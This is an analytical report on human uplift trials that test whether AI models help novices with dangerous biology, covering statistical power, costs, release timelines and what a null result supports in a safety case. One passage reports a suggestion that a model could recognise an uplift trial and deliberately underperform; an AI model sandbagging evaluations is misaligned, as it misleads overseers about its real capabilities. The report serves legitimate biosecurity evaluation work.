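Organisers can often learn more from the same participants by measuring something other than whether they finished. The simplest option is to count intermediate milestones, which more people reach. Detecting a 1.4-fold uplift takes about 1,800 people per arm at a base rate of 6.6%, but only about 100 per arm at 50%. But Active Site notes that a single step is a less direct proxy for completing the whole process.

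Milestones also have to come early enough to be useful. Hong and colleagues found that their milestones came rather late and so didn't distinguish people who had made good early progress from those who had made almost none. For virus production, fewer people in the treatment arm reached the milestone (13%) than completed the task (18%). The milestone used a different measurement, and the organisers had lowered the threshold for completing the task.

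Researchers could get more detail by recording the furthest step each person reached and analysing the results with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps. Hong and colleagues' version gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI models helped people get further, depending on the task. But it assumes that AI improves the odds of getting further by the same factor at every step. That is doubtful for cloning, where the treatment arm was ahead until the last step and then fell behind. The recorded steps also have to reflect real progress. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the people recorded as requesting the correct DNA for cloning had also requested incorrect pieces.

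Measuring how long participants take can reveal a benefit even when most of them eventually succeed. In the 2025 trial, pass rates for pipetting were similar, at 82% with models and 78% without, but the median time to pass was about two days with models and three without. The difference in speed was significant in a test comparing the two arms' progress over time (p = 0.016) but not in a comparison of average times (p = 0.36), so this evidence is mixed. Time is also an indirect measure of danger, because an attacker may not be in a hurry. In this trial, it partly reflected how people divided their days between tasks.

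Pooling tasks in a Bayesian model can make an estimate much more precise. Pooling the three core tasks narrowed Hong and colleagues' interval from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the new interval is about half as wide, an improvement that would normally take nearly four times as many participants. The extra precision depends on assuming that models have similar effects on different tasks.

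### Changing the design

A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the model, can also reduce the number of participants. If participants' scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial needs a quarter as many people as one with separate arms. This design can work for written questions, but people who learn cell culture with a model's help can't unlearn it before trying again without one.

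Giving each person more questions does not make up for recruiting too few people. A plan that several people write together also counts as only one result. RAND's 2024 study had only four to six teams per condition, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

Organisers can also make the task easier or harder, though it isn't obvious which is better. Active Site's experience suggests making it easier, so that more people succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. They suggest adding obstacles that people without AI would struggle to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples or missing materials.

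Whether a hard or an easier task is better depends on the effect the organisers expect. If a model raised the success rate from zero to 21.6%, the gap would be the same as the one Hong and colleagues planned for, but a trial could detect it with about 30 people per arm instead of 75. A hard task is therefore efficient if the model enables many people to do something they otherwise couldn't, but it is the worst choice if the model only doubles a very low success rate. An easier task is the safer choice when the organisers don't know what to expect, but it may miss a model's ability to help with the hardest steps.

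Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that everyone provides data on every segment. In the 2025 trial, people who failed at cell culture could not attempt virus production, so there was no data on how they would have done at it. However, splitting the procedure means the trial no longer tests whether people can carry their own work through from start to finish.

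Hong and colleagues recommend either a larger pilot, which would help organisers choose the right difficulty, or a longer trial that gives people more time to finish. A small pilot gives a poor estimate of a low base rate. If the true rate is 6.6%, there is about a one in four chance that nobody in a pilot of 20 will succeed.

The 2025 trial can now serve as a much larger pilot for similar trials, since METR considers the trial's baseline for novice ability one of its main contributions. But only five of the 76 people succeeded, so the true base rate could be from about 3% to 14%. Detecting a doubling could therefore require between 130 and 880 people per arm.

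Organisers could reuse an old control arm instead of recruiting a new one. If they knew the base rate exactly, they would need less than a third as many people. But they would lose the benefit of randomisation, and any difference between the old participants and the new ones could look like uplift. Testing several models in one trial is safer, because the models can share a new control arm. Comparing two models against the internet would take three groups of 350 people instead of four.

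A more radical idea is to replace human participants with simulated ones. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) points out that recruitment budgets limit human studies, while extra responses from a language model cost almost nothing. In its example, a study with 100 people would have only about a 52% chance of detecting a small effect. But a thousand simulated novices would only give a more precise estimate of how the simulation behaves. An uplift trial is meant to measure how well real people use a model, and they may make mistakes that simulated novices would not.

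### Trials with ten people per arm

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists several published trials with very small groups, including one with ten people per condition and another with eight. Neither found a significant difference, which was likely with groups this small unless the models had a very large effect.

A trial might have ten people per arm and a task that each person either completes or fails. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, at least four people with the model must succeed for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result. If one person in the control arm succeeds, at least six people with the model must. If the success rate without the model is 6.6%, the trial would have about a 2% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate and about a 25% chance of detecting a fivefold increase.

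The pilot at Los Alamos was even smaller, with five people in each group. Three people with a model finished on their first attempt, compared with one without. The ratio is three, but its rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 20, so the result is compatible with the model halving people's chances or greatly increasing them.

Trials that score written plans can detect smaller effects with the same number of people, because a score contains more information than a pass or fail. With eight to ten people per arm, such a trial has 90% power to detect a difference of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations, which is still a very large effect. Kelly and colleagues recommend planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate, which would take about 110 to 190 people per arm even at the usual 5% significance level.

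Some models have had effects large enough to detect in a small trial. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons-acquisition plans, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group. If the reported spread of 13 points was a standard deviation, the difference was almost three standard deviations. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4 was 17 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations if the scores varied by a similar amount. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists the Opus 4 result as significant and the Sonnet 4 result as not significant. Sonnet 4 may still have helped, because a 17-point gap is near the limit of what a trial with such small groups can reliably detect.

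Small groups are even less informative about whether anyone could produce a plan that works. Every participant in that trial made at least one critical error, but even if all ten people in a group fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. For a group of eight, the limit is 31%. These limits come from an exact calculation, because the rule of three gives slightly high values for small groups.

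## What does a trial cost, and can it keep up with model releases?

The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, gave this figure in an article for METR. For comparison, he put the cost of two question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and the larger LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, at an estimated $0.4 million and at $2.9 million respectively. A developer can rerun a question set on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But Righetti points out that models now beat most of these tests within months, which brings the yearly costs of the two methods closer together.

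### Would a larger trial cost much more?

Righetti argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed. The organisers have to design and pilot the tasks and get ethical approval, however many people they recruit. Once they have the participants, adding another model is straightforward.

The organisers twice added a model to an existing treatment arm in 2025. But people in that arm could use any of the models, so the trial couldn't show how much each one helped. Measuring a new model separately takes another group of about 75 people, each of whom needs bench space, materials, supervision and pay for up to 156 hours.

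By a rough calculation, adding another arm to the trial would cost between a little over $200,000 and about $930,000. Hong and colleagues report that participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would have been about $450,000, almost a quarter of the $1.9 million. The low estimate assumes that only participant pay would increase, and the high estimate assumes that every cost would rise with the number of participants. Either is cheaper than a separate trial, which would also need its own control arm.

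Smaller effects require larger trials, and the same two assumptions give a range for those trials. The sample sizes below assume a 6.6% base rate and 90% power.

| Aim of the trial | People needed | Cost if only pay rises | Cost if everything rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise of 15 percentage points | 180 | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Detect a doubling | 700 | $3.5 million | $8.7 million |
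| Rule out a doubling | 1,000 | $4.4 million | $12 million |
| Rule out an uplift of 1.5 times | 3,000 | $10 million | $37 million |

The true figures probably fall between the two columns, because materials and supervision also cost more when more people take part. A large AI company could afford any of these trials, but a nonprofit would struggle to pay for most of them.

Laboratory space may be a tighter limit than money. Hong and colleagues split their participants between morning and afternoon sessions so there would be enough workstations. If their laboratory was close to full, a trial with 700 people would need five rounds of eight weeks, or about nine months, and developers would release new models between rounds. Running the rounds at the same time would avoid this, but it would require several laboratories, each with its own staff.

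Righetti considers staff the main obstacle, especially people good at running operations. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It also relied on safety officers to watch the participants, couriers to collect samples, an independent statistician, and a three-person committee to decide who had attended enough sessions. Righetti thinks later trials could be faster, but expects new problems to take up some of the time saved. For example, staff have to teach novices to get good answers from new models, and read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the models gave bad advice.

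His article also advertises jobs at Active Site, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, very few people have run a trial like this, and a funder can't quickly increase their number. He is probably right that staff matter more than money for a repeat of the 2025 trial, but both would seriously constrain a trial several times larger.

### How old were the models when the results came out?

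According to Righetti, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. He counted four frontier models launched during the 2025 trial's eight weeks of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session.

The timeline below shows the trial alongside some of the main model releases. The last column counts from the day the trial began, so the models it started with were a little older than the column shows.

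| Date | Event | Months since the trial began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins, with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 | 0 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 1 |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends | 2 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results | 8 |
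| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos Preview | 9 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 13 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 14 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra | 14 |
| November 2026 | SecureBio and RAND researchers publish their reanalysis of the trial | 17 |

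When the results came out, the models that participants had used throughout the trial were at least eight months old, and Anthropic had released three newer versions of Opus (4.1, 4.5 and 4.6). Releases did not slow afterwards. OpenAI released one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and a more capable one in August, and had unveiled GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi (2026).

A trial of a more recent model would have had the same problem. If Active Site had started an identical trial of Mythos 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, the laboratory work would have ended in August and the results would have come out in about February 2027. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, before those results would have been available.

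The delay occurs outside laboratory work too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also came out in February 2026 and tested models from the first half of 2025. Its participants only answered questions and worked on a computer, so much of the delay must come from organising a study and analysing the results.

### Testing an earlier version

Developers can save time by starting a trial before the model is finished. Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later. Because trials with people take longer than automated tests, the company ran them on an earlier snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. It chose the snapshot using automated test scores and its own knowledge of how the versions differed. It then argued that the snapshot was about as dangerous as the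 final model because their scores were close.

This argument assumes that automated tests would detect any change that matters to a human user, yet developers need trials partly because models already score near the top on many of those tests. When both versions do, the later one could be considerably more helpful without scoring much higher. Further training could also improve something the tests don't measure, such as how clearly the model explains a difficult step. The argument is more convincing when the two versions are only a short time apart, so a developer that relies on it should publish the snapshot's date and both sets of scores.

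Anthropic also used an earlier snapshot for Mythos 5.1 and called it "representative". The system card's summary states that all the risk evaluations used the final version, but its detailed section states that people generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only one. That version sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks, and Anthropic thought some of the errors its testers noticed might be worse in it than in the released model. The company did not think the refusals and underperformance significantly affected its conclusions. Any effect would have made the model look less capable than it was.

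### Leaving the trial out

Anthropic also allows itself to skip uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. In July 2026, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Claude Opus 5, with no uplift trials or expert red teaming, because it judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area.

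The automated tests gave only limited support for that judgement. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the version of the Virology Capabilities Test that Anthropic used at the time, and slightly lower on the updated version it adopted later. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

Anthropic therefore relied partly on an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

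Three runs are not much evidence, and they measured what the models could do alone. Someone working with Opus 5 could tell it to stop checking and move on, so a model that fails alone might still help a person about as much as Mythos 5 does. An uplift trial could have tested this. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests might miss some of what happens when people use a model for real research.

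A developer can more easily justify skipping a trial if a recent one tested a model that is at least as capable, because it can treat that result as an upper limit on the new model's uplift. But if the developer is wrong about which model is more capable, or if the earlier trial was too small to be informative, it has no good estimate of uplift for either model.

### Exercises that fit before a release

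Some exercises are short enough to finish before a release. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise, although specialists were still better at noticing technical problems.

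Pairing each biologist with an expert user reduces the risk that a model looks weak because people use it badly, and with a defensive task, nobody has to plan an attack. But the design assumes that success at protecting crops is informative about success at making weapons. It also had no group working without the model. Seven of the nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without it, but people can be wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's first software trial, programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

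However, a short exercise can have a control arm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a two-day study that Amazon ran on a model before release. Non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. On the first day, some worked with the model and some without it, and comparing the two groups gave an estimate of how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch. On the second day, some of those who had worked without the model revised their plans with its help.

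Amazon confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks and used the findings in its decisions about safeguards and deployment. The comparison between the two days is the weaker part of the study because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having more time.

Outside experts can also test a model quickly without running a trial. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, but still needed human judgement. SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had begun a limited release.

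All of these exercises assess what people write or say, on the assumption that better plans would make an attacker more capable. The 2025 laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Short exercises may still be useful for finding large changes between models, which a developer could then study in a longer trial.

### Running trials on a separate schedule

Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is unrealistic. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, with several models in each. Developers would keep running automated tests on every new model and use the trials to check how well those tests predict real uplift.

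In the simplest version, each trial would add one point to a graph of uplift against test scores. The 2025 trial supplies the first point, with high test scores but no clear uplift on the core tasks. At two trials a year, finding a reliable pattern would take several years, especially if each uplift estimate was as uncertain as the first. The automated tests would also need room for scores to rise, because once models score near the maximum, their scores can't show which gives more uplift.

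Researchers could learn more from each trial by building new tests from participants' mistakes, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar with the 2025 trial when they identified the bad advice that had misled participants and checked whether 2026 models still gave it. This is a cheap way to update an old trial, but it can't reveal new mistakes people might make with a newer model.

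Two trials a year would not be enough to keep the evidence current. If each trial took eight weeks and the results took another six months to publish, the latest evidence would describe models that were current 8 to 14 months earlier. If the organisers published within a month, this lag would fall to 3 to 9 months. They could also give developers the main result before finishing the paper.

The time of year could be another problem. The 2025 trial ran five days a week during the university summer holidays, and most participants were undergraduates. A winter trial with the same hours might have to recruit a different group of people, which would make its results harder to compare with the summer trial's.

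For periods when developers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial in which new participants keep joining as new models come out. The organisers would not have to set up a new study each time and could report on a model as soon as enough people had used it. But every new model would start with no participants. A laboratory that can take 153 people every eight weeks could assign about 75 of them to the newest model, which is enough to detect only a large effect. The organisers would also have to keep recruiting people for the control arm so that the comparison stays fair.

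Righetti also suggests that AI companies pool their money or that public AI safety institutes run the trials. Companies already pool some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund Active Site's 2025 trial alongside Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design. A public institute could be more independent of the companies, but it might also publish less, as UK AISI has with its own laboratory studies.

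### When a release can't be reversed

Righetti's proposal depends on whether developers can act on a result that arrives after release. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model, which people can use only through the company's service. He considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the possible harm is too great to accept even for that long, or if the next trial is too far away.

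Developers can change safeguards after a release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update made in August, about two months after the model came out. When Fable 5's safeguards react to a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. The update reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

In this case, Anthropic was relaxing the safeguards because they had blocked too many harmless questions. It could tighten them in the same way, but customers would be less pleased, and the company would have to accept that based on a trial whose results might be ambiguous. Tightening them also can't take back what users have already learned or the plans they have already written with a model's help.

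With an open-weight model, the developer has no such option. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it and try to remove its safeguards. A trial that finishes after release could influence the developer's next model, but it couldn't undo the release. Developers therefore need the strongest evidence before release, when they have the least time to collect it. Reflection's trial of Beam, an open-weight model, gave 20 novices five hours each.

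A developer could make time for a longer trial by first offering the model only through its own service and releasing the weights after the trial. Outside researchers and businesses would have to wait several more months to use the model without restriction. The delay would also do little for safety if an equally capable open-weight model was already available.

Slow trials of closed models might still help with these decisions. If open-weight models reach the same level several months later, a trial that finishes too late for the closed model could finish before a comparable open-weight model is released. Developers would have to show that the two models are similar enough for the result to apply to both, which raises the same problem as comparing an early snapshot with a finished model.

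### What had changed by the end of 2026?

Parts of these proposals were in place by December 2026, but there was no regular series of laboratory trials. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial but does not appear to have published a second laboratory trial. It has also suggested extending the method to chemical synthesis, specialised biological design tools and participants with doctorates. UK AISI had commissioned RAND's trial of cyberattack skills, so at least one public institute was already paying outside researchers to run large trials.

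Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models and aren't tied to new releases. These would be a natural place to publish the results of slower trials. In April 2026, the company said it was supporting longer-term studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect the risk, but it did not say when they would finish.

The largest new source of money is the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab, part of a £165 million initiative, according to the Hindustan Times. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the lab's first projects will focus on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The lab's broader aims include understanding biological threats, which could cover uplift trials, but the published plans don't mention any.

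OpenAI and Anthropic have committed mainly computing, usage credits and model access to the lab. These would cover the AI in a treatment arm, which is a small part of what a trial needs. A trial also needs money for staff, laboratory space and participants' pay, which the government's contribution could provide if the lab decided to run trials.

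## What does a null result allow a safety case to claim?

A null result means that the trial found no statistically significant difference between its two arms. A developer that cites one in a safety case, as evidence that its model doesn't help attackers, has to justify each step from the trial to that claim. The trial observed volunteers doing a harmless task with particular models, while the claim is about real attacks with the model the developer plans to release.

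The 2025 laboratory trial is the best public example for checking those steps, although Hong and colleagues did not present it as part of any model's safety case.

### An inability argument that rests on a trial

Clymer and colleagues describe inability arguments, in which a developer shows that its model can't do the proxy tasks and won't become able to do them while it is in use. The developer also has to argue that its red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

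Goemans and colleagues' template divides a similar argument about cyberattacks into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The template allows for human uplift experiments, and they note that the value of these depends on whether participants match real attackers in skill and determination. However, they work through the details only for automated tests.

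An argument that rests on a trial needs at least seven premises:

1. The trial could have detected the smallest uplift that would matter.
2. The task was no harder than the threat task.
3. The participants were at least as capable and determined as the attackers.
4. The participants got as much help from the model as the attackers would.
5. The model gives no important help with other routes to the same harm, or with stages of the attack that the trial left out.
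6. The tested model was at least as helpful as the one the developer deploys.
7. The other premises will stay true until a stated date.

If all seven hold, a null result supports the conclusion that the model won't materially raise these attackers' chances of success before that date. This conclusion covers only the difference the model makes. The 2025 trial couldn't support a claim that novices are incapable of the work, because nine of them completed the core tasks, five without AI.

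Because the argument needs every premise, small doubts accumulate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the seven premises above, and the premises were independent, it could be only about 48% confident that all of them held. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case might justify more confidence if several separate arguments supported the same claim.

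### Could the trial have detected an important uplift?

The first premise depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. The 2025 trial could reliably detect a fivefold increase in success on the core tasks, but it had at best about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling. The premise therefore holds only if a doubling would be tolerable. Active Site accordingly said that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". To claim that there was no important uplift, the organisers would have needed an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

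Developers sometimes claim more from weaker evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that, because its trial was small and had a significant outlier, Reflection "can only conclude" that neither model offers novices material uplift. But a small sample and an outlier are reasons to doubt any conclusion about uplift, including the conclusion that there is none. Reflection did treat the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

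### Was the task no harder than an attack?

The 2025 trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. It was harder partly because participants had only 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions, while an attacker could read every evening and keep trying for a year. The second premise therefore does not strictly hold.

Making the task in an uplift trial easier by leaving out a stage can hide uplift, because it removes an opportunity for the model to help. This differs from testing a model alone, where an easier task is the cautious choice because failing it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. Suppose a model doubled an attacker's chance of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but made no difference to the bench work. If the stages were independent, the model would double the attacker's overall chance of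 success, but a trial of bench work alone would find no uplift.

Goemans and colleagues warn that developers may have an incentive to choose tasks on which their model does badly. A developer could also get a null result from a trial by choosing a task so hard that almost nobody in either arm completes it. A safety case should therefore explain why the organisers chose the task and report how many people in the control arm succeeded.

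### Were the participants like the attackers?

A safety case has to specify which attackers it covers, and "novice" has no agreed definition. The sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or technology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which sets out Amazon's method, defines a biology novice more narrowly, as someone who has completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not a biology degree.

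In the 2025 trial, half the participants came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and technology, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. Some of them might have been too inexperienced for Amazon's study. Most were still undergraduates, so they had less training than the science graduates described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. They also worked alone, while *STREAM* describes a group that could divide the work.

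In cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people with more biology experience benefited more from the models. But few participants had much experience, so this comparison shows little about graduates.

An attacker's determination is harder to match, because the hourly pay and completion bonus that participants received for following the study protocol are weak substitutes for it. But dropouts don't explain the low success rate, since counting only the 64 participants with model access who met the attendance requirement would raise the rate from about 5% to 6%.

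The third premise holds reasonably well for a lone undergraduate with ordinary motivation, but not for a graduate, a determined group or an unusually talented individual.

### Did participants get enough help from the models?

How much elicitation a safety case needs depends on the attacker's skill. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers but expect much more for skilled ones, including giving the model extra tools and training it further. By that standard, four hours of training in AI use was reasonable preparation for participants representing ordinary novices in mid-2025.

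Hong and colleagues' trial did not establish how much the models could help skilled users. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also found that novices can leave much of a model's ability unused. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with better tools built around the models.

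The models might also perform below their full ability. Turning off the safety classifiers did not remove any refusals that a developer had trained into the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a model could also recognise an uplift trial and underperform in it, and offers this as one possible explanation for the slightly worse protocols that biologists wrote with Claude Opus 4.6. There is no direct evidence for this, and the difference could be due to chance. A developer relying on a null result should still check the transcripts for refusals, unusually poor answers and signs that the model recognised the test.

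The fourth premise therefore holds for typical novices at the time, but not for skilled users or for novices with another year of practice.

### Are the other routes covered?

The fifth of the seven premises has the least support. The 2025 trial tested laboratory skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. An attacker might use a different weapon or obtain a pathogen in another way. The framework Amazon used also covers acquiring resources, preparing a weapon, deploying it and avoiding detection, and the trial tested none of these.

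Laboratory work may not be what limits an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had made the agent but did not find an effective way to release it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood than laboratory work. A model that is poor at teaching cell culture could still be good at logistics.

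A null result for one type of attack doesn't rule out uplift for others. If Amazon's planning study had covered only biology, it would have missed the uplift it confirmed for radiological attacks.

Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ways to cause harm. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones either. But it is hard to establish which way is easiest, especially when governments keep some attack methods secret, and it isn't obvious that building a virus from scratch would qualify.

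### When does a null result expire?

The sixth premise concerns the model. The 2025 trial gave participants several leading models without safety classifiers, so its result covers both those models and the more restricted public versions. It doesn't cover later models. The reanalysis of the trial found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, which is a specific reason to doubt that the result applies to them.

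The argument would weaken with time even if the developer never changed its model. People get better at using AI, and other companies build software that makes models more useful. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study repeated with the same people six months later could give a different result because they would be more familiar with the technology. Clymer and colleagues recommend including a margin of safety, forecasting such improvements, and monitoring the model after release.

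A safety case should therefore give its null result an expiry date. Righetti proposed running two trials a year. If a result is accordingly valid for six months after the laboratory work ends, the 2025 result expired on 22 February 2026, four days after Hong and colleagues published it.

Something could invalidate the null result before the fixed review date, so a developer should also reopen the safety case if it releases a more capable model, if someone builds a much better tool for laboratory work, or if investigators discover a real attempt at misuse. Goemans and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how the developer will revise its case and how it will take the model offline in an emergency.

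A null result from current users can support a safety case only for a closed model. The developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, so its safety case has to cover future users and tools, and the null result gives little evidence about those.

The control arm's result should stay valid longer than the treatment arm's, because it measures what novices can do with the internet alone, and new models don't directly change that.

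### How much should the result change someone's mind?

A null result can still make some hypotheses less likely, even though significance tests treat it as a failure to find an effect. To calculate the change, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds someone gave one hypothesis over another before the trial by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second.

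Suppose someone thought before the trial that there was a 50% chance that models made no difference and a 50% chance that they multiplied success on the core tasks by 2.25, roughly the uplift experts had forecast.

Nine people succeeded, and four of them had access to models. When success is rare and the arms are nearly equal in size, the probability that a given success came from the treatment arm is about R ÷ (1 + R), where R is the risk ratio. That probability is 50% if models made no difference, and 69% (2.25 ÷ 3.25) if they multiplied the chance of success by 2.25.

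The likelihood of four successes with models and five without is then proportional to:

- 0.5⁴ × 0.5⁵ = 0.00195 if models made no difference
- 0.692⁴ × 0.308⁵ = 0.00063 if models multiplied success by 2.25

Dividing the first by the second gives 3.1. The data therefore favour no uplift by about three to one, and the probability of the 2.25-fold uplift falls from 50% to 24%. The same calculation for other uplifts gives:

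| Uplift compared with no effect | Odds in favour of no effect | Probability of the uplift, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 2.25 times | 3.1 to 1 | 24% |
| 3 times | 6.3 to 1 | 14% |
| 5 times | 31 to 1 | 3% |

The approximation makes little difference here. With the exact size of each arm and the base rate that best fits each hypothesis, the odds against a 2.25-fold uplift are about 3.4 to one, and the odds against a 1.5-fold uplift are still about 1.5 to one.

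The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold uplift and almost no evidence against a small one. Even for the 2.25-fold uplift, the conclusion depends heavily on prior belief. Someone who was 90% sure of that uplift before the trial should still think it about 74% likely afterward. Because likelihood ratios multiply, a trial with twice as many successes, split in the same proportion, would raise the ratio against that uplift from about three to one to more than nine to one.

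This example uses only the main outcome. Participants with model access did better on most of the separate tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled those tasks, they estimated a 78% probability that models improved success on the core tasks at least slightly. That estimate is compatible with the example because it includes very small uplifts, which the example did not consider as a possibility. Together, the two calculations suggest that a modest uplift is plausible and a very large one unlikely.

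### Why a surprising null was still useful

Parry and colleagues collected the forecasts by surveying 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median prediction for how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Who made the forecast | Internet only | With models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
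| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, but much of their error came from misjudging how well novices would do without AI. The gap between their forecasts with and without AI implies a smaller uplift than the superforecasters expected. These differences are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

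The result was especially surprising for the treatment arm. If the true success rate for people with models were 27%, about 21 of the 77 would finish on average, but only four did. At that rate, a result that low would occur about once in a million trials.

A trial can be too small to measure uplift precisely and still rule out a widely held expectation. Only four of 77 people using models succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for their success rate. This is useful for a safety case because the danger depends partly on how many people could succeed, as well as on how much of that success is due to the model.

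Some overestimation was predictable. *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects and found that people overestimated effects on average, although their forecasts were still informative. Someone who knew this would have expected a smaller uplift than the survey's median.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that an accident or attack in 2028 would cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

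The modest change fits their view of laboratory skill. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. They evidently thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the overall risk much less than fivefold. By the same reasoning, finding no uplift in the laboratory should reduce the overall risk only somewhat.

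After learning the result, respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. This would be slow progress. Many of the same people had misjudged the 2025 result, so a developer shouldn't use their forecast to extend the expiry date.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Even a perfect trial of novices would leave out the people a model might help first. Experts know what to ask, can recognise bad advice and have the skills to act on good advice. By the time novices start succeeding in trials, models may already have been helping trained people for some time, so developers who wait for that evidence before adding safeguards could act too late.

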